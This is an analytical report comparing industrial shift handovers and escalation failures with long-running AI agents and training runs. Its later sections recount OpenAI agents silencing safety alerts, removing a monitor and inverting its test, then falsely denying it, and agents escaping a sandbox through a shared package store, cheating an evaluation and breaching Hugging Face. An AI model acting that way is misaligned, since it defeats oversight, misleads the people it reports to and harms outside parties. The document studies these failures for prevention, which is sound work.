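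Vaughan argues that the engineers and managers were mostly following their organisation's rules, though they had departed from the original expectation that the seals would not be damaged at all. The Line 6B operators, by contrast, habitually exceeded a written limit. In both cases, people took each harmless result as evidence of safety, but a run of successes is weaker evidence than it feels. If each launch had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row, as happened before *Challenger*, would still be 38%.

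Many organisations relax a limit and have no accident, and sometimes the original limit was too strict. To tell a sound revision from drift, an outsider can ask who approved the new limit, what evidence they had apart from the lack of accidents, and what result would make them restore the old one.

### Fast and slow stops on pipelines

A good escalation rule should lead staff to stop the operation before anyone knows exactly what is wrong. The Keystone pipeline ruptured in Kansas at 9:01 p.m. on 7 December 2022. In the same minute, according to PHMSA (2024), the control centre received a leak alarm for a volume imbalance and then an emergency trip alarm. A controller began an emergency shutdown at 9:07, and staff had isolated the line by 9:20. Technicians did not find the break until 12:15 a.m., so a crew that had waited to locate the leak before shutting down would have pumped for three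 more hours.

Even so, about 12,937 barrels (543,000 gallons) escaped, nearly two-thirds of the volume of the Line 6B spill. Stopping quickly limits the damage but can't recover what a large, high-pressure pipe loses in the first minutes.

The control room also could not have corrected the cause of the Edwardsville rupture that morning. The 22-inch line broke at 8:15:21 a.m., and NTSB found that a moving slope had overstressed a weld. The size of the spill, about 147,000 gallons, is a poor measure of how well the controllers responded, because it also depends on the hole, the pressure and the distance between valves.

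Two other Marathon accidents allow a better comparison of responses within one company. PHMSA's *Failure Investigation Report* (2015) covers a diesel pipeline rupture at Ashmore, Illinois, in September 2008. The control centre in Findlay, Ohio, received pressure alarms at 9:43 and a leak alarm at 9:44, and shut the line down. At Fillmore, Indiana, on 24 September 2022, a leak warning came at 12:43 p.m., 32 minutes after staff had started a pump downstream. According to PHMSA (2024), staff attributed this warning and another to the pump. They shut the line down at 11:13 p.m., at least ten and a half hours after the first warning, when they had heard from a 911 centre.

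Two kinds of evidence arrived a minute apart at Ashmore, whereas at Fillmore a routine action provided a ready explanation, as the planned shutdown had on Line 6B. An escalation rule is most useful in cases like Fillmore, because staff who already have an explanation are least likely to stop the operation on their own judgement.

A controller may also stop the operation on weak evidence from outside. When a fire marshal's office in Virginia called Colonial Pipeline's control centre for help at 8:53 p.m., the controller discussed the call with an inspector and began shutting down two lines as a precaution. NTSB reports that Colonial had shut the pumps and main valves by 9:17, and that after midnight its lead operator still did not know whether its pipeline was the source. Colonial could investigate for hours because the lines were no longer running.

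### Hawaii: a false alert and no quick way back

The opposite mistake is to escalate a danger that doesn't exist. On the morning of 13 January 2018, the night supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency ran a missile drill without trouble and decided to repeat it, unannounced, as the day shift took over. In *Presentation on Preliminary Report on Hawaii False Emergency Alert* (2018), James Wiley of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) explains that the supervisor chose the shift change because it would be a difficult time to respond.

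The supervisor called the day shift's warning officers at 8:05 a.m., according to MPR News' *Hawaii worker thought missile alert real* (2018). The message wrongly included the words "This is not a drill". One officer believed it and sent a real alert to phones and broadcasters across the state at 8:07. Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* (2018) reports that other workers understood it was an exercise.

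Two supervisors were on duty, but neither provided enough oversight. The FCC's final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, attributes this to a misunderstanding between them. NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert* adds that the day supervisor was not in the proper location. The agency also let one officer send a missile alert without confirmation from a second. Since colleagues had recognised the drill, a second officer would probably have caught the mistake within seconds.

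Retracting the alert took much longer than sending it. The agency posted its first official denial on social media at 8:20, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, and the all-clear reached phones 38 minutes after the original message. The agency had planned how to warn the public but had no procedure for withdrawing a false warning. With a prepared correction, the same officers could have retracted the alert at once.

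The number of people needed to approve a serious step should depend on whether the step can be reversed. One person should be able to stop a pipeline, because operators can restart it if the stop was needless. A missile alert should require a second person's confirmation, because nobody can undo the fear that a false alert causes, as in Hawaii, and confirming a real alert delays it only slightly.

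### Stop-work authority

Many companies grant stop-work authority, which lets an employee at any level halt a task when a hazardous situation appears imminent (Safety+Health, *Stop-work authority*). They usually promise not to punish a worker who uses it, even if the danger turns out not to be real.

Workers still hesitate to stop a job. SHRM's *Stopping unsafe work* reports reasons that include being new to the job or crew, intimidation, and colleagues who insist that they have always done it this way. New workers are also the most likely to see a hazard that the crew has stopped noticing. The United Steelworkers, a North American union, has published a guide to negotiating stop-work programmes. According to Safety+Health, the guide warns that many worksites have ineffective ones.

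Stop-work authority also failed to stop a unit in time at a BP refinery near Toledo, Ohio, where a fire killed workers in September 2022. The US Chemical Safety Board counted more than 3,700 alarms in the preceding 12 hours, about 51 every ten minutes. It found that the refinery had not used stop-work authority or any other means to shut down or move to hot circulation in time (*US Chemical Safety Board issues final report into fatal 2022 fire*, Hydrocarbon Processing, 2024). Staff dealing with one alarm after another had little time to decide that the whole operation should stop.

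Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, found that workers often stopped work, but usually to decide how to do the job rather than to prevent an accident. Procedures rarely led them to stop. *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work* (Greenshields, 2017) draws the harsher conclusion stated in its title, but it is a student thesis based on six interviews in western Canada. Neither study measures whether stop-work authority reduces accidents.

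People have been found to pause a job readily to discuss it, but they may be less willing to shut down a pipeline. A pause among workmates takes a few minutes, while a shutdown interrupts other people's work and leads managers to ask questions. Stop-work authority allows an operator to shut down despite these consequences, but the operator still has to justify the decision. An escalation trigger requires the operator to stop once a time limit has passed, so anyone who wants to keep running has to justify that instead.

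## Shifts and handovers in long-running AI work

A training run can last for months and an agent can work for days, so the people and programs responsible for the work change while it continues. Engineers take turns answering alerts, and over longer periods teams inherit systems that others built. An agent's work also passes from one session to the next, or to a sub-agent that it starts to do part of the job.

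| Who changes | Typical interval | What the successor receives |
|---|---|---|
| On-call engineers | Half a day to a week | Open incidents, and notes if someone kept them |
| Teams that own a run or service | Months | Code, settings, workarounds and documentation |
| Agent sessions and sub-agents | Minutes to hours | Only the text and files that software supplies |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that AI systems at OpenAI triage almost all initial security alerts before human analysts see them. An analyst starting a shift therefore inherits a list that software has already sorted.

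### On-call engineers and incident command

Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book edited by Betsy Beyer and colleagues, describes the usual arrangement in large software companies. A primary responder carries the pager for a set period, and a secondary responder takes the page if the primary doesn't answer. Google expects a response within about five minutes for the most urgent services and 30 minutes for others. A team in one location that fills both roles in week-long shifts needs at least eight engineers to keep each on call no more than one week in four. Companies with offices on different continents can pass the pager between them to avoid night work.

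In a serious incident, one person, the incident commander, keeps track of the whole problem and assigns repairs and announcements to others. The outgoing commander hands over by asking, "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stays on the call until the successor firmly accepts. Everyone working on the incident learns who is in charge. This is the same exchange as when a plant operator says "I have the unit".

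The procedure applies only if someone has declared an incident. If several responders each see a small oddity and none of them declares one, there is no commander and no one is required to do a formal handover.

### Two published training runs

Meta published an unusually full record of a training run when it released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in 2022. The engineers kept a logbook of the day-to-day work from late 2021 to January 2022. *OPT* (Susan Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months, or roughly one every 41 hours. It also estimates that there were more than 70 automatic restarts.

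Some problems needed more judgement than a broken machine did. The loss, a measure of the model's error that should fall during training, sometimes rose sharply. The engineers then went back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and continued training with a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment smaller. The checkpoint had to come from before the trouble began, which could be earlier than the visible rise in the loss, so they also looked at two internal readings that tended to become abnormal when the loss did. An engineer coming on call needs to know which checkpoints and settings colleagues have already tried, or they may repeat a restart that has already failed.

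Automation had taken over most of this work by the time of Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The training run it describes used about 16,000 processors and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, but only three needed significant manual intervention. If eight engineers had shared the duty equally, each would have handled such a case about once in five months, with fewer disturbed nights than the OPT team but much less practice.

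Neither paper describes how its rota was staffed, and developers rarely publish rotas for newer runs. The public evidence therefore covers what broke much better than who was on duty or what they told the next person.

### Faults too slow to page anyone

Between August and early September 2025, three bugs made some responses from Anthropic's Claude models worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the dates:

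| Fault | Began | Effect | Correction began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
| A faulty setting corrupted output | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| New code exposed a compiler bug | 25–26 August | Wrong choices of the next word in some models | 4 September |

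Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply, but engineers did not immediately connect them with the change.

An invented example shows why the early fault was hard to see. Suppose users complain about 2% of good answers and half of bad ones. The complaint rate would rise from 2% to about 2.4% if 0.8% of answers were bad, and to 9.7% if 16% were bad. A responder on a single shift could not pick out the smaller rise if the rate normally varied by half a percentage point from day to day. Averaged over the 24 days before 29 August, the same rise would be nearly four times the normal variation in a 24-day average, provided that the days varied independently.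 Somebody has to be responsible for looking at the longer period, because each person on the rota sees only a few days of it.

Averaging complaints over a longer period would not have identified the bugs by itself, because real complaints also rise and fall for other reasons. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, and the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. The company responded with more sensitive evaluations and plans to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

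The history of the compiler bug goes back to December 2024, when engineers added a workaround because the software sometimes dropped the most probable next word. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault. Anthropic does not blame a change of staff, but any team that inherits a workaround needs to know why it was added and what result would show that it is safe to remove.

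OpenAI lost some audit logs, which record activity on customers' accounts, for about three months after a migration. In November 2025, it split a large service into smaller ones and failed to set one value correctly, so the new service dropped some of the logs. A separate fault disrupted the monitoring, and no alert existed for a fall in the number of logs. The loss therefore raised no alarm, as can happen when a plant alarm is suppressed. OpenAI opened an incident on 19 February 2026, after customers had reported the gap.

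### How an agent's work passes to a new session

A language model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once. Software around the model, called a harness, puts the instructions, the conversation and tool results into this window. A long job eventually fills it. If the harness then starts a new session, the model has only the information about the old one that the harness supplies.

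Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares long-running AI work to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. In one failure it lists, agents attempted too much at once and ran out of context midway, leaving broken code and no notes. In another, agents in later sessions saw the existing progress and wrongly declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them from start to finish.

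In Anthropic's remedy, the first agent prepares the project for later sessions. It writes a script to start the application, a progress file and a list of required features (more than 200 for one web application), all marked as failing. It saves these in a version-control system, which keeps a history of every change. In each later session, an agent reads the progress file and recent history, starts the application and runs a basic test before adding anything. It then works on one feature, tests it, saves the change and updates the notes.

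The progress file corresponds to a plant's shift log, and the next session uses the feature list to decide what to work on. The opening test matters most because it can expose a mistake in the notes. If the last session recorded a feature as working but the test fails, the new session has evidence that doesn't depend on those notes. However, the procedure doesn't transfer responsibility. An agent session can't be contacted the next morning the way an operator can be called at home, so a named person still has to be responsible for the job.

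A harness can also keep one session going by compaction, which replaces the older part of the context with a summary. In a later post, an engineer at Anthropic explains that compaction preserves continuity, while a fresh session gives the agent a clean context but relies on a good handover file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early as it approached what it treated as its context limit. Compaction did not stop this, so the engineer used fresh sessions. Opus 4.5 mostly did not have this problem, so he stopped using them. Handover rules for agents may therefore need revision with each new model, whereas a refinery can keep a good log format for years.

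The engineer also found that agents praised their own mediocre work, so he had a separate agent check it. Early versions of this evaluator identified real problems and then dismissed them as unimportant. He had to read its logs and revise its instructions several times before its judgements were reasonable. His account covers a handful of projects and has no controlled comparison, but it agrees with the evidence from Three Mile Island that bringing in a newcomer is not enough.

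An agent can also lose the record of its reasoning within a single session. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, so that a session left idle for over an hour would discard its older reasoning once. A bug caused the session to keep discarding reasoning at every turn. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the agent kept working, increasingly without a record of why it had made its earlier changes. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug had passed human reviews, automated reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers took over a week to confirm the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

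### What summaries leave out

*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction removes 90–99% of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. It also finds that summaries become less stable in length and content as the context grows, so two summaries of the same work may preserve different information.

Instructions about how to work are especially easy to lose. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) calls them side constraints and tests whether they survive compaction, using a set of cases named ConPACT. The cases vary a constraint's content, wording and position in the conversation. On naturally occurring constraints from coding sessions, no method tested retained more than 28.6%. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an average of 17% on ConPACT.

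When a summary drops an instruction, the loss is hard to notice because the main task can continue without it. An agent can keep building a login page even if "don't touch the customer database" is missing from its summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) finds that, in real sessions between users and agents, summaries drop instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as specifications of what to build. A benchmark that scores only the finished product would miss much of this loss.

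Repeated summaries compound the problem. If a constraint has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it has a 59% chance of surviving five and a 35% chance of surviving ten. Once it is lost, later summaries can't restore it unless the agent or harness goes back to the original record.

The opposite fault is to carry forward something that nobody established. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examines 29 sets of instructions for writing summaries and finds that most call for decisions and next steps. Much of the resulting reasoning had no source in the agent's observations, and the model generated it anew at each compaction. Most failed runs followed a specific entry in a summary. An agent that starts from such an entry is like an incoming operator who hears "column separation" before seeing the pressure trend.

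Summaries can also make a claim look more authoritative than it was. Suppose an agent reads on a web page that it may delete old files, and its memory keeps only "may delete old files". *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that memory systems dropped the limits on a source's authority in this way in 48 of 49 system-model combinations. Labelling each memory with its source's authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions in those tests.

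These results support keeping constraints outside the summary, in their original words. Both studies that discuss ConPACT support this, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that a separate extraction step preserved most constraints. It also describes a cheaper way to shorten the context, by replacing old tool results with placeholders and leaving the rest unchanged. On a standard set of programming problems, agents using this method solved as many as agents using summaries. This shows that agents can sometimes finish their work without a rewritten history, but it doesn't show which method better protects constraints.

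Outdated notes also need to be removed. A log entry such as "Technician on the way" is useful at 18:00 but dangerous if it is still there at 22:00. When facts changed, memory systems that only added entries performed worse than no memory, while systems that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate.

### OpenAI's incidents of 3 and 6 October 2026

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's internal monitoring during ordinary coding work. The monitors checked for misalignment, or behaviour that departs from what the people responsible intend. In both cases, an instruction changed as it passed between an agent and a sub-agent.

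On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running the GPT-6.1 Sol model to turn employee feedback from Slack, a workplace messaging service, into evaluation tasks. The researcher told it not to post messages there, which Mynavi News says was to prevent an information leak. Later, the process stopped because the monitor couldn't save its findings. The researcher asked for a repair, and the agent gave the job to a sub-agent. By then, 82 messages had passed since the original instruction, according to SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*.

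Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes a parent agent that first concluded that a ban on messages did not cover automatic safety alerts. Its sub-agent agreed and warned against silencing them. The parent agent then reversed its position and ordered the alerts off, and the sub-agent complied. The monitor kept recording findings, but no alert reached a person. The parent agent told the researcher only that no messages had been sent.

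On 6 October, a user asked a GPT-6 Astra agent to copy part of an existing program into the user's own code while leaving the user's tools unchanged. The existing program had no monitor. Another agent had told Astra never to disable monitoring, even temporarily. When Astra delegated the work, it weakened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the program it was copying. Both agents then treated the monitor as something they could remove.

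The migration removed the monitor and reversed the test that protected it, so that the test failed if the monitor was present instead of if it was missing. An engineer who saw only that every test had passed would have been reassured, even though that result now showed the monitor was gone. Astra reported the migration as complete without mentioning the change. When the user asked about it directly, the agent replied, "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. OpenAI calls the denial false.

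| | Sol, 3 October | Astra, 6 October |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | Do not post messages in Slack | Never disable the monitor |
| Change during delegation | It grew to cover security alerts | It shrank to "as appropriate" |
| Monitor | Kept running and saving its findings | Removed from the migrated code |
| Link that broke | Nobody saw the alerts | The new code could not generate any |
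| Report to the user | True but incomplete | Incomplete, then false |

A test that only counts how many constraints survive a handover would miss the failure on 3 October, because the agent kept the instruction but applied it too widely. Passing on the instruction's purpose might have helped, because if the aim was to keep employee feedback from leaking, the sub-agent had less reason to cut off alerts to the company's own security team. In the 6 October incident, the original wording would have been clear enough. A harness could automatically attach such instructions to every delegated task and prevent agents from paraphrasing them, though neither incident shows how reliably an agent would obey them.

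OpenAI detected both incidents on the day they happened, according to Mynavi News. Neither was rated P0, the company's highest severity level and the only one that immediately pages the security team. No automatic system stopped either run. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) notes that OpenAI listed no outside parties as affected. The harm was the loss of a warning path, which could have mattered much more if something else had gone wrong that day.

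The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI had also seen several cases in which agents launched other software with monitoring off, though the agents themselves remained monitored. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a failure rate from these cases without knowing how many such launches were properly monitored.

In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI said the agents had "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" the safeguards. It has not concluded that they were trying to escape oversight. The agents may have followed the instructions too eagerly without understanding why monitoring mattered, or the models may tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify it. OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet.

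The published details aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, and Astra had an explicit warning, so ignorance of the monitor can't fully explain what happened. The false denial is also consistent with an attempt at concealment. However, the Sol agent left the monitor's findings intact, and Astra was copying a program that had no monitor. OpenAI plans paired evaluations, which could, for example, give agents the same migration with either a monitor or an ordinary component that they might remove. Over-literal copying would be the better explanation if agents removed both equally often, while removing the monitor more often would favour a tendency to avoid it.

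### Where the comparison with a plant breaks down

Speed is the most obvious difference. An agent that takes one action every five seconds will take 120 actions in the ten minutes a person may need to respond to a crisis. In its account of the July 2026 breach, OpenAI says safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". A person coming on shift can still review what happened and decide what to do next, but can't be the only means of stopping a fast sequence of actions.

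Serious handover failures also become more frequent as the number of agents grows. If one handover in 1,000 goes seriously wrong, a plant with two shifts a day has such a failure about once every 16 months. The July breach involved about 1,200 agents by METR's count. If that many agents each handed work to a new session once a day, the same error rate would produce more than one serious failure a day.

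Many copies of one model don't provide as many independent opinions. Two copies may misread an instruction in the same way, particularly if one wrote the other's briefing, whereas two human operators may have trained at different plants and remember different accidents. The October cases are mixed evidence on this. Astra and its sub-agent reached the same wrong conclusion, but Sol's sub-agent objected at first. It had no separate route to a person and gave way to its parent.

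Plant workers can also switch off their own alarms, as the drillers at Pryor Trust did. An agent that writes software can go further during a normal task by changing the alarm, the test that checks it and the report that says the job is done. A later session that reads only those records would find them consistent. Evidence that the alarm still works therefore has to come from somewhere the agent can't edit. SMARTmania reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its Codex coding agent is harder to disable because it runs in the service that handles requests to the model.

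A developer can save the exact text that passed between two agents, whereas the Line 6B investigators had only people's memories of the handover. The developer can also restore the situation just before the handover and rerun it many times. OpenAI says it will do this with the October cases, so it may learn how often the same briefing leads to the same mistake, which no one can measure for a human crew.

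## Warnings before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

OpenAI detected the October incidents on the day they happened. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had taken almost eight weeks to understand a more serious case, when agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During those weeks, one team noticed the agents' behaviour, on-call staff assessed an alert about it, and incident responders repaired some of the damage.

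The main source is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026. It lists the agents' actions to the minute but has only a few sentences on what staff noticed and decided. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing its handling of such incidents.

### The evaluation and the shared store

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. They ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents used a research model OpenAI did not intend to release, and a few used GPT-5.6 Sol.

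The agents could install software from Artifactory, a store of software packages that many sandboxes shared. The store itself could reach the internet, so an agent that took control of it could get out of its sandbox.

Some tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the breach. An agent that could not solve its task tended to look for another way to pass, and the store was one of the few things it could reach.

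### What staff saw, and when

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note in the store asking others for a missing file | OpenAI reports no response |
| About 26 May | They used the store to reach the internet | An internal team noticed messages and disallowed internet access |
| 26–27 June | They gained administrator control of the store | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
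| 4–6 July | Their heavy use put the store out of service | Responders found the administrator-level compromise and rebuilt the store |
| 7–8 July | They regained internet access and began a new message board | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16–17 July | They were attacking OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the breach; OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
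| 19–20 July | They took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | A new alert led OpenAI to the link with Hugging Face |

The May messages came from training runs, not from ExploitGym. Agents that needed missing files left notes in the store, and other agents found the notes and replied, so the store became a message board. OpenAI describes the internal team's observation in one sentence, without identifying the team or saying whom it told.

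The alert on 27 June was for a port sweep, in which a program checks many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They also found that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff then advised that stopping the run was not required. The agents had gained administrator control the evening before, but OpenAI does not suggest that anyone discovered this before July.

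The store failed late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC the next day and had a rebuilt store online by 01:16 on 6 July. They removed the sandboxes' shared credentials, blocked the route to administrator control and reported the flaw to the store's manufacturer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the report, the rebuild also erased the message board.

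OpenAI paused some evaluations during the repair and approved their restart on 7 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers agents that started from about 21:00 UTC that day. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt store. The repair therefore kept the new agents off the internet for about three hours. Later that day, agents built another message board by a different method.

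The agents extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July. That afternoon they began running their own commands there, and within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them, but do not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

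On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an attack involving "tens of thousands of automated actions", as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the discovery that OpenAI was responsible a "stunning turn of events".

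The alert that led to the discovery of OpenAI's involvement came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned the company's own systems. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, and its records of the attack contained the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

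### How long the warnings lasted

The link was discovered about 55 days after the internal team's observation and 23 days after the June alert. The first figure is approximate because OpenAI dates the observation only to "around" 26 May. During both periods, somebody at OpenAI already had part of the evidence.

Another 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the alert on 19 July. OpenAI reports no alert in between, so the failure came before anyone had a signal to recognise. The attack on Hugging Face apparently never set off an alarm at OpenAI. Staff learned of it because the agents later attacked OpenAI's own systems.

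People would have had time to act on the earlier warnings if they had understood them. The first theft from Hugging Face came 14 days after the June alert and about 46 days after the May observation. Even after the evaluations resumed, more than three days passed between the agents' first contact with the internet and the theft. An on-call responder could have stopped the runs in that time, but would have had much less chance of keeping up once the attack was spreading from server to server.

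### Recognition, handover or escalation

OpenAI describes teams, responders and on-call staff but does not attribute any delay to a shift change, and there is no published evidence that one crew failed to tell the next about the message board. The case resembles shift changes at plants because successive groups of responders dealt with the same underlying problem in May, June and July, and each needed to know what others had already found.

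| Missed chance | Main failure | Basis for the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Escalation | A team saw the behaviour, but OpenAI describes no action as a result |
| 27 June | Recognition, and probably escalation | Responders found the message board, but the on-call staff saw no need to stop |
| 5–6 July | Handover between responders | The incident leaders did not know of the message board that the June responders had found |
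| 7 July | Recognition | Staff restarted the evaluations after repairing the store, without dealing with the agents' behaviour |
| 17 July | Recognition, on weak evidence | OpenAI treated itself only as a possible victim |

The handover failure is the easiest to establish. OpenAI says that the June responders linked the port sweep to an improvised message board, but that on 5 and 6 July the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response. The two investigations were eight days apart. OpenAI does not say whether the June responders wrote down their finding or whether anyone in July looked for earlier alerts about the same store, so the finding may have gone unrecorded or unread.

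This gap affected the repair. Responders who saw only a compromised server had good reason to close the flaw and rebuild the server. If they had known about the message board, they would also have had to ask why agents that were supposed to work separately had learned to cooperate, and whether they would do so again. The rebuild removed the messages but did not change the agents' tendency to write them. The research model had trained while the board and the internet access were available, and OpenAI's later review of one of its training runs found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on.

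The May observation could have been the most useful warning. Training runs for the new research models began in May and June, so OpenAI might have changed the training before the behaviour became established. By 27 June, stopping an evaluation could still contain the agents but could not undo what the model had learned.

The contact on 17 July is much weaker evidence of a failure. The attack on Hugging Face had ended four days earlier, and a customer that hears of a breach would be expected to ask about its own data. But OpenAI was running autonomous hacking tests, so it also had reason to check whether the "automated actions" were its own. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had compared records that day, OpenAI might have stopped the agents before they took over its research cluster on 19 July. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had already noticed the name of OpenAI's server.

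### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI says the wider implications of the message board and the internet access "were not yet understood" when it resumed the evaluations. It also argues that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security specialist may see an intruder exploiting a server, while an alignment researcher may see a model learning to get round its restrictions. Both descriptions were correct here, and either specialist might not have known what to do alone.

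Missing monitoring also played a part, as OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding work, not on research runs. The evidence in that reasoning was often explicit. On 26 June, the first agent believed to have gained administrator control of the store noted that other agents had made a bulletin board there. Anyone reading the log could have learned this without having to infer it from network traffic.

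The explanation that this kind of incident was unfamiliar fits July better than June. Leaders who saw only a damaged server may well have been confused, but the responders on 27 June had already identified the message board. Unfamiliarity also does not explain why the May observation led to no reported action, since the internal team evidently recognised that the internet access was disallowed. It may simply be that nobody had told these people which findings they had to pass on, or to whom. OpenAI plans to introduce escalation triggers and clearer decision rights, among other remedies, which suggests that it sees a gap of this kind.

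In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The LessWrong commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* quotes OpenAI's blog summary as saying that they "should have". Only the summary's wording implies that the actual response fell short.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour on site at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Those agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

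Most of these agents were trying to pass the evaluation by cheating. Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary for Redwood, that they had a universal cheat within four hours. They kept going because they believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the answer, and they hoped Hugging Face's servers would reveal how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

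The review also found that the agents did not escalate. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and at least one refused to join it. But a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, others that they had no user to notify. One agent found a private key in the logs and called for urgent containment, but it sent the message to the other agents. A reporting channel might have helped, although agents that had decided to cheat might not have used it.

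The search may have missed cases. The transcripts were so long that the three researchers delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied. The counts of agents and messages come from logs and are more reliable than the descriptions of motives.

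The review's scope limits what it can show about staff:

- OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out both the May observation and the alert of 19 July. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.
- The researchers agreed to answer seven questions about the models and their behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned remedies were outside the scope.
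- They spent six days on site, in three visits. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information, although the researchers say that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.
- They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also acknowledge worrying that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

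The review therefore provides good independent evidence of what the agents did, but almost none of what staff knew. The 27 June alert fell within the agreed dates, but none of the seven questions covered the response to it. Several OpenAI researchers told the reviewers that these models had been improvising message boards since at least May. That supports OpenAI's account of when the behaviour began, but the researchers may have learned of it only after the breach.

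### Outside criticism

Critics first objected to the lack of information. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for the company to explain how its models had escaped. Another LessWrong commentary, *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace*, called it "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure" that agents had run for days without human monitoring, but gave OpenAI some credit for disclosing its role quickly.

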